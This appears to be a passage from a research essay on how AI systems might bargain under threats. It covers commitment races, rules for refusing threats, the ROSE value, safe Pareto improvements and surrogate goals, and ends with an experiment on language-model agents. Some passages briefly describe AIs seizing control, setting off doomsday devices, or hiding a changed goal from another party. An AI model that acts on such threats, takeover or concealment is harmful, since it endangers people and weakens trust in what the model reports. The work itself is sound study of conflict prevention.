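Dai developed updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows whichever policy looked best from its starting beliefs, even after it has learned more. If an attacker demands resources from an updateless AI, the AI considers whether giving in to such demands would have been a good policy from the start, given that the policy might encourage attackers, rather than whether giving in would now be better than being attacked. Supporters hope that such an AI could avoid the race because it would not need to make commitments in advance. It could work out later what it would have committed to, and act on that.

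Kokotajlo thinks adopting this theory is like making a large number of commitments at once, so agents could race to adopt it. The policy an AI chooses also depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose an AI playing the game with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2 thinks 70% of the AIs it might meet will study its policy and adapt to it, and the other 30% have already bound themselves. If it always holds firm, it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, counting a clash as 0. If it gives in to committed opponents, the AIs that study it will all commit, and it expects only 0.2. It therefore holds firm, as would any AI that expects more than a quarter of the others to adapt. If two such AIs meet, both get nothing, and neither changes its policy on learning what the other has done, because each still judges the policy by its starting beliefs.

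It is also unclear which beliefs should count as the starting ones. An AI may want to use its present intelligence to judge a policy from an earlier point of view, but much of that intelligence comes from what it has learned since. If it goes back too far, it commits in ignorance, but if it doesn't go back far enough, it may already know about another AI's demands and treat them as fixed.

Real AIs also have limited computing power, so they have to decide how long to think before settling on a policy. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could keep learning about the world and about bargaining in general, but postpone the dangerous part, working out what particular opponents might commit to, until it had found a good way to deal with them.

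Similarity between the AIs could also slow the race. If two AIs are so alike that they are bound to make the same choice, each can expect that if it commits early, the other will too. In the simple game, they would then get 0.5 each by holding back and 0 each by committing, so they would hold back. The less alike their reasoning is, the less either can rely on the other making the same choice.

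## Refusing threats and keeping them out of the weights

If everyone knows that an AI refuses threats, other AIs have little reason to make them. In Treutlein's game, AI 2 would get 2 by attacking after a refusal and 4 from the deal without threats, so if it foresaw the refusal, it would not commit to the attack, and the successor would have weights of 1:1.

An AI can adopt a policy of refusing threats without anyone else's consent. AIs could also agree on a bargaining rule that doesn't count threats, but this rule needs the consent of the party that would have made the threats.

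### Yielding rarely enough

Treutlein thinks it reasonable to assume that rational agents refuse to be coerced. A party that follows this policy does not treat a threatened attack as its disagreement point. The web article *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that giving in encourages others to extort you, whereas an ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you.

Refusing every time is harmful if a threat arrives anyway, for instance from an AI that committed to its threat before it knew the policy. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin argues for giving in sometimes, but just rarely enough that the threatener gains nothing by making threats. The idea builds on a rule that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised for responding to unfair offers.

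Suppose a successful threat gains the threatener G, and a refused one costs it C. If the target yields with probability p, the threatener expects pG − (1 − p)C. This is a loss when

p < C/(G + C)

If a threatener gains 3 when the target yields and loses 1 when it refuses, the target can yield just under 25% of the time without making the threat profitable. In Treutlein's game, AI 2 gains 0.75 from threatening if AI 1 yields and loses 2 if AI 1 refuses, relative to the deal at (4, 4), so AI 1 can yield just under 73% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that one opponent in ten threatens regardless of AI 1's policy, and that the others threaten only if they expect to gain.

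| AI 1's policy | Does a threat pay AI 2? | AI 1's payoff if threatened | AI 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Yield just under 73% of the time | No | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Always refuse | No | −3 | 3.3 |

Yielding to threats 73% of the time is better than always yielding as long as fewer than half of opponents would make threats regardless of the policy. Always refusing is better than always yielding only if fewer than 21% would. The drawback of yielding 73% of the time is that if AI 2 does make the threat, there is a 27% chance it will have to carry it out.

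Yudkowsky's original rule applies to the ultimatum game, in which one party proposes a division of 10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the responder thinks 5 each is fair and the proposer demands 8, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/8. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 5 it would get by offering an even split.

| Proposer's demand | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average | Average lost to refusals |
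|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The responder can lower its probability of accepting a little more as the demand rises, so that greedier proposers do slightly worse. It isn't trying to punish anyone, because the other side may honestly have a different idea of what is fair. In Kokotajlo's story, two AIs go to war because one defends the Nash deal and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal, though their disagreement is tiny. On the quarter-circle frontier with fallbacks of 0 and −0.5, party 2 could accept party 1's Nash demand almost 95% of the time without making that demand profitable.

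The rule works best when a clash would be very bad for the threatener. In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, so tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. A driver facing someone who has committed to going straight can swerve 97% of the time, which leaves the committed driver with an average of 1.85, less than the coin toss would give.

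### Where the rule is hard to apply

To calculate p, the target has to know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose the target believes that the threatener loses 1 from a refusal, when it actually loses 0.2. If the target yields 25% of the time and the threatener gains 3 from a successful threat, the threatener gains 0.6 on average. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse.

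Reputation makes C, the threatener's cost of carrying out a threat, harder to estimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later ones more credible, and that a member of the mafia may gain respect by doing so. According to the article, the effect on the threatener's reputation is still probably bad in most cases, though this is far from certain. A threatener with many other targets could gain overall from carrying out a threat, which would make C negative. No rate of refusal by one target would then make its threats unprofitable.

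If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out its threat, the formula gives p = 0, so the target always refuses. The threatener then gains nothing, but it also loses nothing by trying. The target is better placed in merger talks, because a refusal usually ends the talks and the threatener loses what it would have gained from merging. A threatener could also rewrite its preferences so that it enjoys attacking, which would reduce its apparent loss from carrying out the threat. To avoid rewarding this, the target would have to base its calculation on the goals the threatener had before the change.

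Samin uses "stone" for a player who does the same thing whatever anyone else does. He would treat a stone with a threat written on it like any other threatener, because a target that makes exceptions for stones will meet more of them. But in a comment on his post, he says a driver should swerve around a boulder that rolled onto the road by itself, if swerving doesn't lead to more boulders.

Telling these cases apart can be difficult. An AI could refuse more often when the threatener had accurately predicted its policy. But that would reward threateners for committing before they learn anything about their targets, which would start the race to commit.

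Critics also doubt that the losses stay small outside simple games. Two people dividing 10 dollars rarely disagree much about what is fair, but two AIs deciding the future of many different resources might. If each refused most of what the other thought fair, the result could be nearly as bad as if neither ever yielded. They could revise their ideas of fairness after repeated refusals, but then either could push the other into a worse deal by continuing to refuse.

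### More options can hurt

Samin's rule starts from a fair deal but doesn't define which deals are fair. If both AIs regarded the outcome of Nash's threat game as fair, AI 1 would accept (2.5, 4.75) every time. To protect itself, AI 1 needs a standard of fairness that doesn't depend on AI 2's weapons.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looks for such a standard by asking which axiom makes the coco value depend on threats. The coco value is the threat-game split for parties who can pay each other. Diffractor blames the axiom that a party never gets less by gaining options, and uses the game of Chicken as a counterexample. If your car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent swerves and you do well. If you then get a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes you worse off.

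The axiom enters the proof of the coco value as follows:

1. Suppose you can take only the action that puts you furthest ahead of your opponent at worst. If the opponent had a button that gave you both the coco value, it could do no better than press it.
2. Now you get your other actions back. By the axiom, you receive no less than before.
3. The parties could reach the coco value without the button, so removing it changes nothing.
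4. You must therefore get at least your coco value. Your opponent can argue the same way, so both of you get exactly that.

Diffractor objects to the move from step 1 to step 2. You might make large concessions to someone whom chance had locked into harming you without making any to someone who could choose whether to harm you, but the axiom forces you to treat them the same. Dropping the axiom would lose the advantage Kalai and Kalai saw in it, that parties have no reason to hide useful options.

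### Fallbacks that the parties would really choose

The coco value also relies on a disagreement point that neither party would want if talks failed. Diffractor's first alternative is to use a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point and split the gains over that point equally. In a correlated equilibrium, each party receives a recommended action from a shared random source, and no party can gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. A traffic light works this way, since a driver with a green light does best by going if the other driver stops at red. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

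Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria partly because computers can find them efficiently, whereas Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Any random mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set is easier to work with mathematically. The parties can already coordinate their actions when they make a deal, so assuming they could also do so after talks fail is only a modest addition.

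In Treutlein's game, the only correlated equilibrium is row 2 and column 2, so the disagreement point is (3, 3). If the AIs can pay each other, each gets 4, whereas the coco value gives 1.5 to AI 1 and 6.5 to AI 2.

Diffractor admits that many games have more than one correlated equilibrium and that the proposal doesn't select one. In Samin's version of Chicken, either driver could always swerve, or they could toss a coin to decide who does. All these equilibria already produce the highest total of 4, so there is nothing left to split, and the deal could be (5, −1), (−1, 5) or anything between. The free option to do $1,000 of damage causes the same problem, because its owner doesn't care whether they use it, so using it and not using it are both equilibrium behaviour.

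The other problem arises with three or more parties. To divide the gains by Shapley's method, they need to know what each coalition is worth, which depends on whether the parties outside it act as one party, fight each other, or form coalitions of their own. Diffractor calls the proposal fairly unsatisfying but is confident that it addresses the right issue.

### Building the ROSE value

Diffractor later developed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the simplest case, Alice can only pay and Bob can act. Suppose the action Bob prefers is worth 41 to him and nothing to her, and another is worth 30 to him and 50 to her. Alice pays Bob 11, plus a cent so that he prefers the second action, and he takes it. Ignoring the cent, she ends up with 39 and he ends up with 41, the same as he could have had without her.

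The coco value would give Bob 60.5 and Alice 19.5. If Bob acquired a free weapon that could do 100 of damage to Alice, the coco value would give him 110.5 and her −30.5. The ROSE value stays at 41 and 39.

In this simple case, five conditions leave 41 for Bob and 39 for Alice as the only possible division. Each party gets at least what it can secure alone, no value goes to waste, duplicate options change nothing, Bob never loses by gaining options, and free weapons (buttons that destroy utility) change nothing. Suppose Bob starts with two options, a button that produces 41 for him and 39 for Alice, and the action worth 30 to him and 50 to her. Bob can secure 41 and Alice is sure of at least 39, which uses up the whole 80, so these must be their shares. Adding free weapons doesn't change the shares. Adding Bob's favourite action doesn't either, because he could already get its result by pressing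 the button and destroying Alice's 39. Finally, removing the weapons and the button can't raise Bob's share, and he can still secure 41 with his favourite action, so the shares remain 41 and 39.

When both parties can act, the rule goes as follows:

1. AI 1 goes first and chooses a plan. It assumes that AI 2 will simply do what is best for itself unless paid, and it pays AI 2 just enough to take the action with the highest total instead. AI 1 therefore keeps the highest total available under its plan, minus the most that AI 2 could get for itself against that plan. It picks the plan that makes this amount, e₁, as large as possible.
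2. AI 2 then pays AI 1 to switch to whatever produces the highest total in the whole game, S. AI 1 still gets e₁ and AI 2 keeps the rest.
3. They repeat the calculation with AI 2 going first, which gives AI 2 an amount e₂, and average the results.

With payments allowed, AI 1's share is (S + e₁ − e₂)/2. In Treutlein's game, S is 8. If AI 1 goes first, it plays row 2, where the highest total is 7 and AI 2 could get 3 alone, so e₁ = 7 − 3 = 4. If AI 2 goes first, it plays column 2, which also gives e₂ = 7 − 3 = 4. Attacking in column 3 would give AI 2 only −1 − (−3) = 2, because compared with column 2, the attack lowers the highest total by 8 but lowers what AI 1 could get alone by 6. Each AI's share is therefore (8 + 4 − 4)/2 = 4.

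The hot-dog vendor example shows how far the rules can differ. The table gives the vendors' payoffs before and after vendor 2 finds a free way to scare off $200 worth of vendor 1's trade.

| Rule | Vendor 1 and vendor 2, before | Vendor 1 and vendor 2, after |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | $440, $240 | $340, $340 |
| Equal split from a correlated equilibrium | $440, $240 | Anywhere from $440, $240 to $340, $340 |
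| ROSE value | $560, $120 | $560, $120 |

Under the ROSE value, vendor 2 earns nothing from scaring customers. It also receives only $40 for moving to the airport, compared with $160 under the coco value.

### What the ROSE value guarantees

Diffractor proves that the ROSE value gives every party at least what it could secure against all the others, and that small changes in payoffs change the shares only slightly. Giving a party a button that destroys other parties' utility, and that it can press alongside any action, does not change the ROSE value, however much the button destroys.

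For three or more parties, Diffractor first tried to combine the two-party rule with Shapley's method, but the combination failed in an example where one of the parties is a bomb in a shared house. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, and everyone else wants to prevent the explosion. Almost every coalition would have to bear the loss involved in preventing it, so the method gives the bomb slightly more than −1, and the bomb explodes to get 0 instead. The final version avoids this by putting all the parties in a random order and letting each extract surplus from those after it.

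When the AIs can't pay each other, we can search for the successor's weights as in the threat game, using the ROSE shares instead of the threat-game shares.

On the quarter-circle frontier, lowering party 2's fallback from 0 to −0.5 raises party 1's weight from 0.50 to 0.576 under Nash's rule. But the ROSE weights stay at 0.50, because the best deal party 1 could demand is (1, 0) in both cases. In bargaining problems like this one, a worse fallback changes the ROSE deal only if it lets the other side demand more. The ROSE deal in these problems is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, as long as the loser can still walk away.

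### Where the ROSE value fails

Without payments, a game can have several ROSE solutions. Treutlein's game has three:

| Weights, AI 1 : AI 2 | Deal |
|---|---|
| 2:1 | (4.5, 3) |
| 1:1 | (4, 4) |
| 1:2 | (3, 4.5) |

Column 3 affects none of these solutions, so AI 2 can't use its attack to get a better deal, but the AIs still have to choose a solution. Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining, with each party's worst ROSE payoff as its fallback. Here the fallbacks are (3, 3), and the new solutions give AI 1 between 3.75 and 4.125. After another round, the range is about 3.94 to 4.03. Diffractor has not proved that this works in general, or that every game without payments has a ROSE solution. One reader objected that an obstinate party could still threaten to ruin the whole deal over the small difference that remains.

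Conditional threats are a more serious weakness. Suppose Bob can keep 10 or give it to Alice. At first, every rule lets him keep it. Alice then invents a trap that harms Bob only if he keeps the 10. Whoever goes first can now get all 10, Alice by setting the trap, so the ROSE value gives them 5 each. The coco value would give Alice the whole 10. A more harmful trap would gain her nothing more under either rule.

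Diffractor has since reported finding a different rule that provably resists conditional threats, though much work on it remains. But it isn't obvious that a rule should resist all of them. If the 10 had been Alice's gold and Bob a burglar, the trap would have served as a lock on the door, and a rule that ignored such traps would also remove the protection that locks provide.

The third problem is that the ROSE value rewards help poorly. A reader gave the example of a baker who has made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. The bread is worth nothing to him, so Alice pays him one cent. He could phone her before baking and ask her to commit to $1.01, which covers the $1 he spends on ingredients. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she would have to promise to pay $2.02 if she does. Even then the baker roughly breaks even, and nearly all the gain goes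 to Alice.

The feature that protects Alice from weapons also causes this result. Bob loses nothing by throwing away the bread or by pressing a destruction button, both acts leave Alice worse off, and the rule doesn't reward him for refraining from either. An AI that came to a merger with a resource it had no use for would be in the baker's position. The result also depends on how we model the sale. If we assume that nothing happens unless both agree on a price, the ROSE value puts the price halfway between what the item is worth to the seller and what it is worth to the buyer.

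### Telling a threat from a trade

To refuse threats and accept trades, an AI has to tell them apart. Treutlein cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who argues that the difference between extortion and a fair trade depends on what we take as the default outcome. If a baker asks Alice to pay for bread he would otherwise throw away, he is extorting her if she would normally have the bread, and selling it to her if she would normally have none.

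One possible default is what each party would do if it couldn't influence the other. By this test, a bank that repossesses a house after missed mortgage payments is not making a threat, because it would want the house anyway. Samin accepts this test but adds that the party must not have shaped its own preferences in order to influence others. Taxes are harder to classify, because they are partly a trade for public services and partly a demand backed by prison.

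Another possible default is a world without the other party. Vendor 1 would make $600 at the beach if vendor 2 didn't exist, which is more than it gets under any of the three rules, so ordinary competition would count as extortion under this test. The two tests can also give different results for AIs that do damage as a side effect. Suppose AI 2's factories would shade AI 1's forests. If the default is that AI 2 builds what it likes, AI 1 must give something up to get sunlight, but if the default is that AI 2 isn't there, AI 2 must compensate AI 1 for the shade.

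A reader of Diffractor's essay suggested setting the disagreement point at whatever really happens when bargaining fails. But nobody observes the conflicts that a successful deal prevents, so the reader wondered whether the parties should suppose that some talks fail and base the disagreement point on what happens then.

### The case for counting threats

Abram Demski, who researches decision theory, defended threat-based disagreement points in a comment on the same essay. Diffractor had argued that nobody would want to carry out an extreme threat once talks failed. Demski replied that this assumes a party reconsiders at that point. An agent that chooses whole policies, as in updateless decision theory, can adopt a policy of attacking if talks fail, since the policy gets it a better deal and it then never has to attack. For such agents, the coco value's assumption that threats would be carried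 out is not absurd.

Diffractor's essay partly answers this by arguing that if talks sometimes really fail, the threatener will wish it had chosen another fallback. How often they must fail depends on the game. In Treutlein's game, the attack policy gives AI 2 a payoff of 4.75 when talks succeed and 2 when they fail, while the ordinary policy gives it 4 and 3. The attack policy is better unless talks fail more than 43% of the time, so an occasional breakdown would not deter AI 2. However, Demski's argument supports the victim equally well, because AI 1 can also choose a whole policy and refuse. The argument makes threats credible but doesn't establish who would give way.

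A powerful party also has little reason to accept a rule that ignores its power. The ROSE value counts the power to take things. Suppose two sides each hold half of a pot worth 1, and side 1 would win the whole pot in a war with probability 0.8. Fighting would reduce side 1's payoff by 0.1 and side 2's by 0.3. War is then worth 0.7 to side 1, and the ROSE value gives it 0.7. Nash's rule, with war as the fallback, would give it 0.9, because it also rewards side 1 for the harm war would do to side 2.

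Side 1 would prefer Nash's rule. If side 2 refused to concede 0.9, side 1 would get 0.7 by fighting, the same as under the ROSE value, so it would lose nothing by demanding more. Side 2 could remove the gain from such demands only by refusing every time and accepting −0.1 instead of the 0.1 it could have had by giving in. Side 1 might accept the ROSE value to avoid a small risk of something worse, or because it expected to be the weaker side in other negotiations. The sides would be more likely to agree on the ROSE value before anyone knew who would be stronger.

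### Threats as an obstacle to compromise

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how threats could affect a future shared by groups with different values. They are otherwise hopeful about compromise, because groups that want different things could each get most of what they want by trading. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

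Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a small chance that groups carry out such threats could cancel much of the value of compromise, especially if bad outcomes count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. For example, if 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did 50 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total value would fall from 100 to 49.

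Moorhouse and MacAskill think people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to those who do, even if nobody carries out a threat. They also doubt that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their essay, warns that without such prevention the future could end up worse than nothing.

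The two authors say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public work exists, partly because writing about the subject might make threats more likely. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if prevention requires sacrifices. Samin's rule reduces the number of threats but leaves some chance that the threatener carries out any that remain. An AI that cares far more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about reaching the best ones might find even that chance too high.

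## Making carried-out threats harmless without changing the shares

Even if an AI chooses carefully which threats to refuse, some talks will fail, and a threatener that has committed itself will then carry out its threat. The parties can agree in advance on a less destructive way for talks to fail, while still bargaining as if failure would do as much damage as it does now. Researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The improvement is safe in that nobody has to predict how the talks would have gone.

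### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives would raise armies whatever they decided about the desert. That leaves these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

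| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war. They can avoid the war without settling who should get the desert. Each country tells its representative to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, provided the other country does the same. The representatives still face the payoffs in the table above, so they should choose as before. But a clash of demands between unarmed countries is actually worth 1 to each, and every other payoff stays the same.

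In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, it is 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities, because the instructions never leave either of them worse off.

The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and removing such options from the game does not change their choices.
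- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scales of the utilities.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the players can reach any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium of the game in which they choose instructions. The players must be able to see each other's instructions, and the original bargaining must give each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. It is easy, however, if the representatives choose between meaningless tokens that the players have agreed in advance to translate into real outcomes.

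A safe Pareto improvement cannot change an outcome that is already efficient. Suppose talks always end in (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability, and (3, 3) is also possible. Both parties would gain on average by agreeing on (3, 3), but the agreement would not be safe, because the party that was going to get 4 would get 3 instead.

In a merger, successful deals are already efficient, so the improvement does not change them. In Treutlein's game, AI 1 would still get 2.5 and AI 2 would still get 4.75, with weights of 1:2. The improvement would reduce only the damage from failed talks. It would have no benefit in Nash's threat game, where talks never fail, but it helps when the parties misjudge each other.

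### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an added, unimportant goal meant to draw threats away from what an agent cares about. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, credits Oesterheld with the idea and gives the example of an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. In Treutlein's game, where AI 2's attack would cost AI 1 six units and AI 2 one, it would work like this:

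1. Before talks begin, AI 1 changes its goals so that AI 2 making the sphere would be as bad for it as losing six units. It keeps its original goals as well.
2. AI 2 can now threaten either to attack or to make the sphere. AI 1 is equally likely to give in to both, so AI 2 chooses the cheaper threat. Suppose the sphere costs 0.9 units.
3. The parties bargain from (−3, 2.1) instead of (−3, 2), and Nash's rule selects (2.4, 4.8). AI 1 gives up 0.1 compared with the deal it would have made under threat of attack.
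4. If talks fail, AI 2 makes the sphere. By AI 1's original standards the result is worth 3, not −3.

AI 1 gains from the change if talks fail more than about 1.6% of the time. AI 2 gains too, because it loses less when it carries out its threat.

The surrogate goal must not disrupt AI 1's ordinary behaviour, so Baumann suggests a goal about something that rarely occurs, or one that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. It should also be separate from the original goals, so that AI 2 can't threaten both with one act. A goal with no upper limit, where bigger spheres are worse, is safer than a goal about a single sphere, because a threatener that wants to raise the stakes can make a bigger sphere without adding an attack on the original goals.

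The cost of the surrogate threat is harder to get right. If the change makes threats less profitable, AI 2 may punish AI 1 for making it by harming AI 1's original goals. If it makes them much more profitable, it encourages extortion. Platinum could also become cheaper or scarcer, and costs differ between threateners. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that knows better than its target how much each threat would hurt the threatener itself, for example by damaging its reputation. The paper notes that this makes it hard to keep threats equally attractive while still drawing them to the surrogate goal.

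Copies of one AI would need to coordinate on a surrogate goal. If each adopted a different one, a single attack on the goal they all shared could put more pressure on them than a threat against any one surrogate. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected that once AI 1 cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to delete that concern or protect it with a second surrogate goal. Baumann thinks AI 1 could prevent this by also binding itself to keep its new goals.

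### Simulated conflict

The parties can also agree that if talks fail, they will model the war instead of fighting it, and accept the result. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a simple version in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Two parties dispute a territory and hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would have.

In the earlier dispute over a pot worth 1, war was worth 0.5 to side 1 and 0.1 to side 2, and Nash's rule gave them 0.7 and 0.3. A lottery with the same odds as the war is worth 0.6 and 0.4, because neither side suffers the losses of fighting. If the talks would have failed anyway, both sides are better off with the lottery than with the war.

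The sides must agree on the lottery's odds. If side 1 insists on its own estimate and side 2 on a coin toss, they have a new bargaining problem, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI (safe Pareto improvement) selection problem. They suggest that a party could accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible, since any such improvement would usually be better for both than the original conflict. The loser of the lottery must also be unable to start the real war afterwards.

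The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, gives an example close to a merger, in which AIs A and B negotiate over the values of a successor. A will demand a 50% share for its values whatever happens. B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could keep these demands but add a clause saying that if the other side has a matching clause and the demands conflict, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but less destructively.

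### When each party has its own reason to join

A scheme can benefit everyone once they have all adopted it and still give each party a reason to stay out. A party may fear, for instance, that showing willingness to compromise will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied this with players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A player who uses what they call a renegotiation program starts with its ordinary program and adds a procedure:

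1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, play the ordinary program.
2. Work out what the two ordinary programs would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, carry out the improvement. Otherwise, play the original result.

In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With renegotiation, they can fall back on slot 3. Neither side gains by insisting and then falling back, because slot 3 gives each principal only what they would get if their assistant conceded.

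DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player can always expect to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as with an ordinary one. The main condition is that the player doesn't expect others to treat it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate. They also prove that, under similar conditions, players have reason to accept fallbacks that guarantee each at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In Treutlein's game this guarantee is 2 for each AI, so if talks failed, AI 1 would get 2 instead of −3, and AI 2 would get the same 2 as it would by attacking. AI 1 would still prefer the deal, which is worth 2.5 to it.

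The guarantee covers only disasters that are worse than giving in completely. In the dispute over the pot, both sides prefer war to giving in completely, which would leave them with nothing, so the guarantee does not prevent the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, in games where the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs would lead players to do no better than the guarantee. Macé and colleagues list other requirements: the players commit independently of one another, everyone can verify everyone's commitments, and everyone knows the payoffs. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the core argument may not need independent commitments, though the Center still has to check this.

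### Whether cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

The surrogate goal and the lottery both give one party a reason to refuse the deal. With the surrogate goal, AI 1 would get 3 by its original standards if it refused and let AI 2 make the sphere, but only 2.4 from the deal. With the lottery, side 2 would get 0.4 if it refused, but only 0.3 from the deal. If side 2 bargained with this in mind, it would refuse anything below 0.4, and side 1 would lose the advantage that came from war hurting side 2 more. Side 1 would then have no reason to agree to the lottery. The schemes preserve the shares only if the parties keep making the demands they would make if conflict were still harmful.

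In the simple commitment game, suppose a scheme raises each AI's payoff from a clash from −1 to 0. If the AIs kept committing to high demands 20% of the time, each would expect a payoff of 0.48, up from 0.44. But if they adjusted to the less harmful clashes, each would commit 60% of the time and expect only 0.32, so the scheme would leave both worse off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence requires an AI to make the same demands it would make if the other side had stayed out of the scheme. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would make if it had known beforehand that the other side would stay out. An AI that commits 60% of the time against everyone, because it expects most opponents to join, meets the first condition but not the second. When it meets an opponent that has stayed out, the clashes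 are real and three times as likely as if it committed only 20% of the time. The Center has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

Another approach is to improve every outcome in proportion, so that the temptation never arises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. A crash is worth −9 to each driver. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. A driver can also concede completely, getting nothing and giving the other 8. The drivers play with tokens and agree in advance to turn each result into real actions and payments. For example, if one token says "straight" and the other "swerve", the second driver concedes and receives 3 of the first driver's 8. The four payoffs become −2, 3, 5 and 4, each halfway between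 the old payoff and 5. This halves all the differences between payoffs, so going straight is exactly as tempting as before.

The crash is still bad under this method, and the method doesn't work for every game. If two different efficient outcomes must both stay fixed, no proportional improvement is possible unless the parties can pay each other or bring in someone else. Mergers have this problem because talks could succeed at many points on the frontier. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments make safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. They also show that if the parties can sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens, an improvement exists in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary. But if every AI with resources joined the merger, there would be no outsider to buy the contract.

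### Whether the other side would believe it

If AI 2 thinks AI 1's surrogate goal is a ruse, it will threaten to attack as before. The surrogate goal then doesn't help, but Baumann points out that AI 1 is no worse off than it would be without one, since it still cares about its original goals and responds to the attack as it always would have.

AI 1 will have difficulty convincing AI 2 that it cares about the sphere, because an AI that only pretended to care could refuse every threat against the sphere without losing anything it valued. Once AI 1 really does care, it has a motive to hide this new weakness. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the surrogate goal in from the start. AI 2 might also check by running an accurate simulation of AI 1.

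*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that are easier to check, because anyone who watches the game can see whether a player has broken them. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. A party can detect a forbidden attack without knowing anything about the attacker's goals. Detecting the attack helps only if the parties can punish it, which may be impossible if the attack is severe enough.

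### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. The surrogate goal was to stop other people from burning their own money. The researchers built 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount.

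They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** One prompt detects a surrogate threat, a second translates it into the ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the translation. Each prompt starts afresh, so the model that responds never learns that the real threat was harmless.
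- **Three steps with trained translation.** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the second step.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. For fine-tuning, they trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. They also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because an agent with this goal should not try to prevent money from burning in those cases.

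| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

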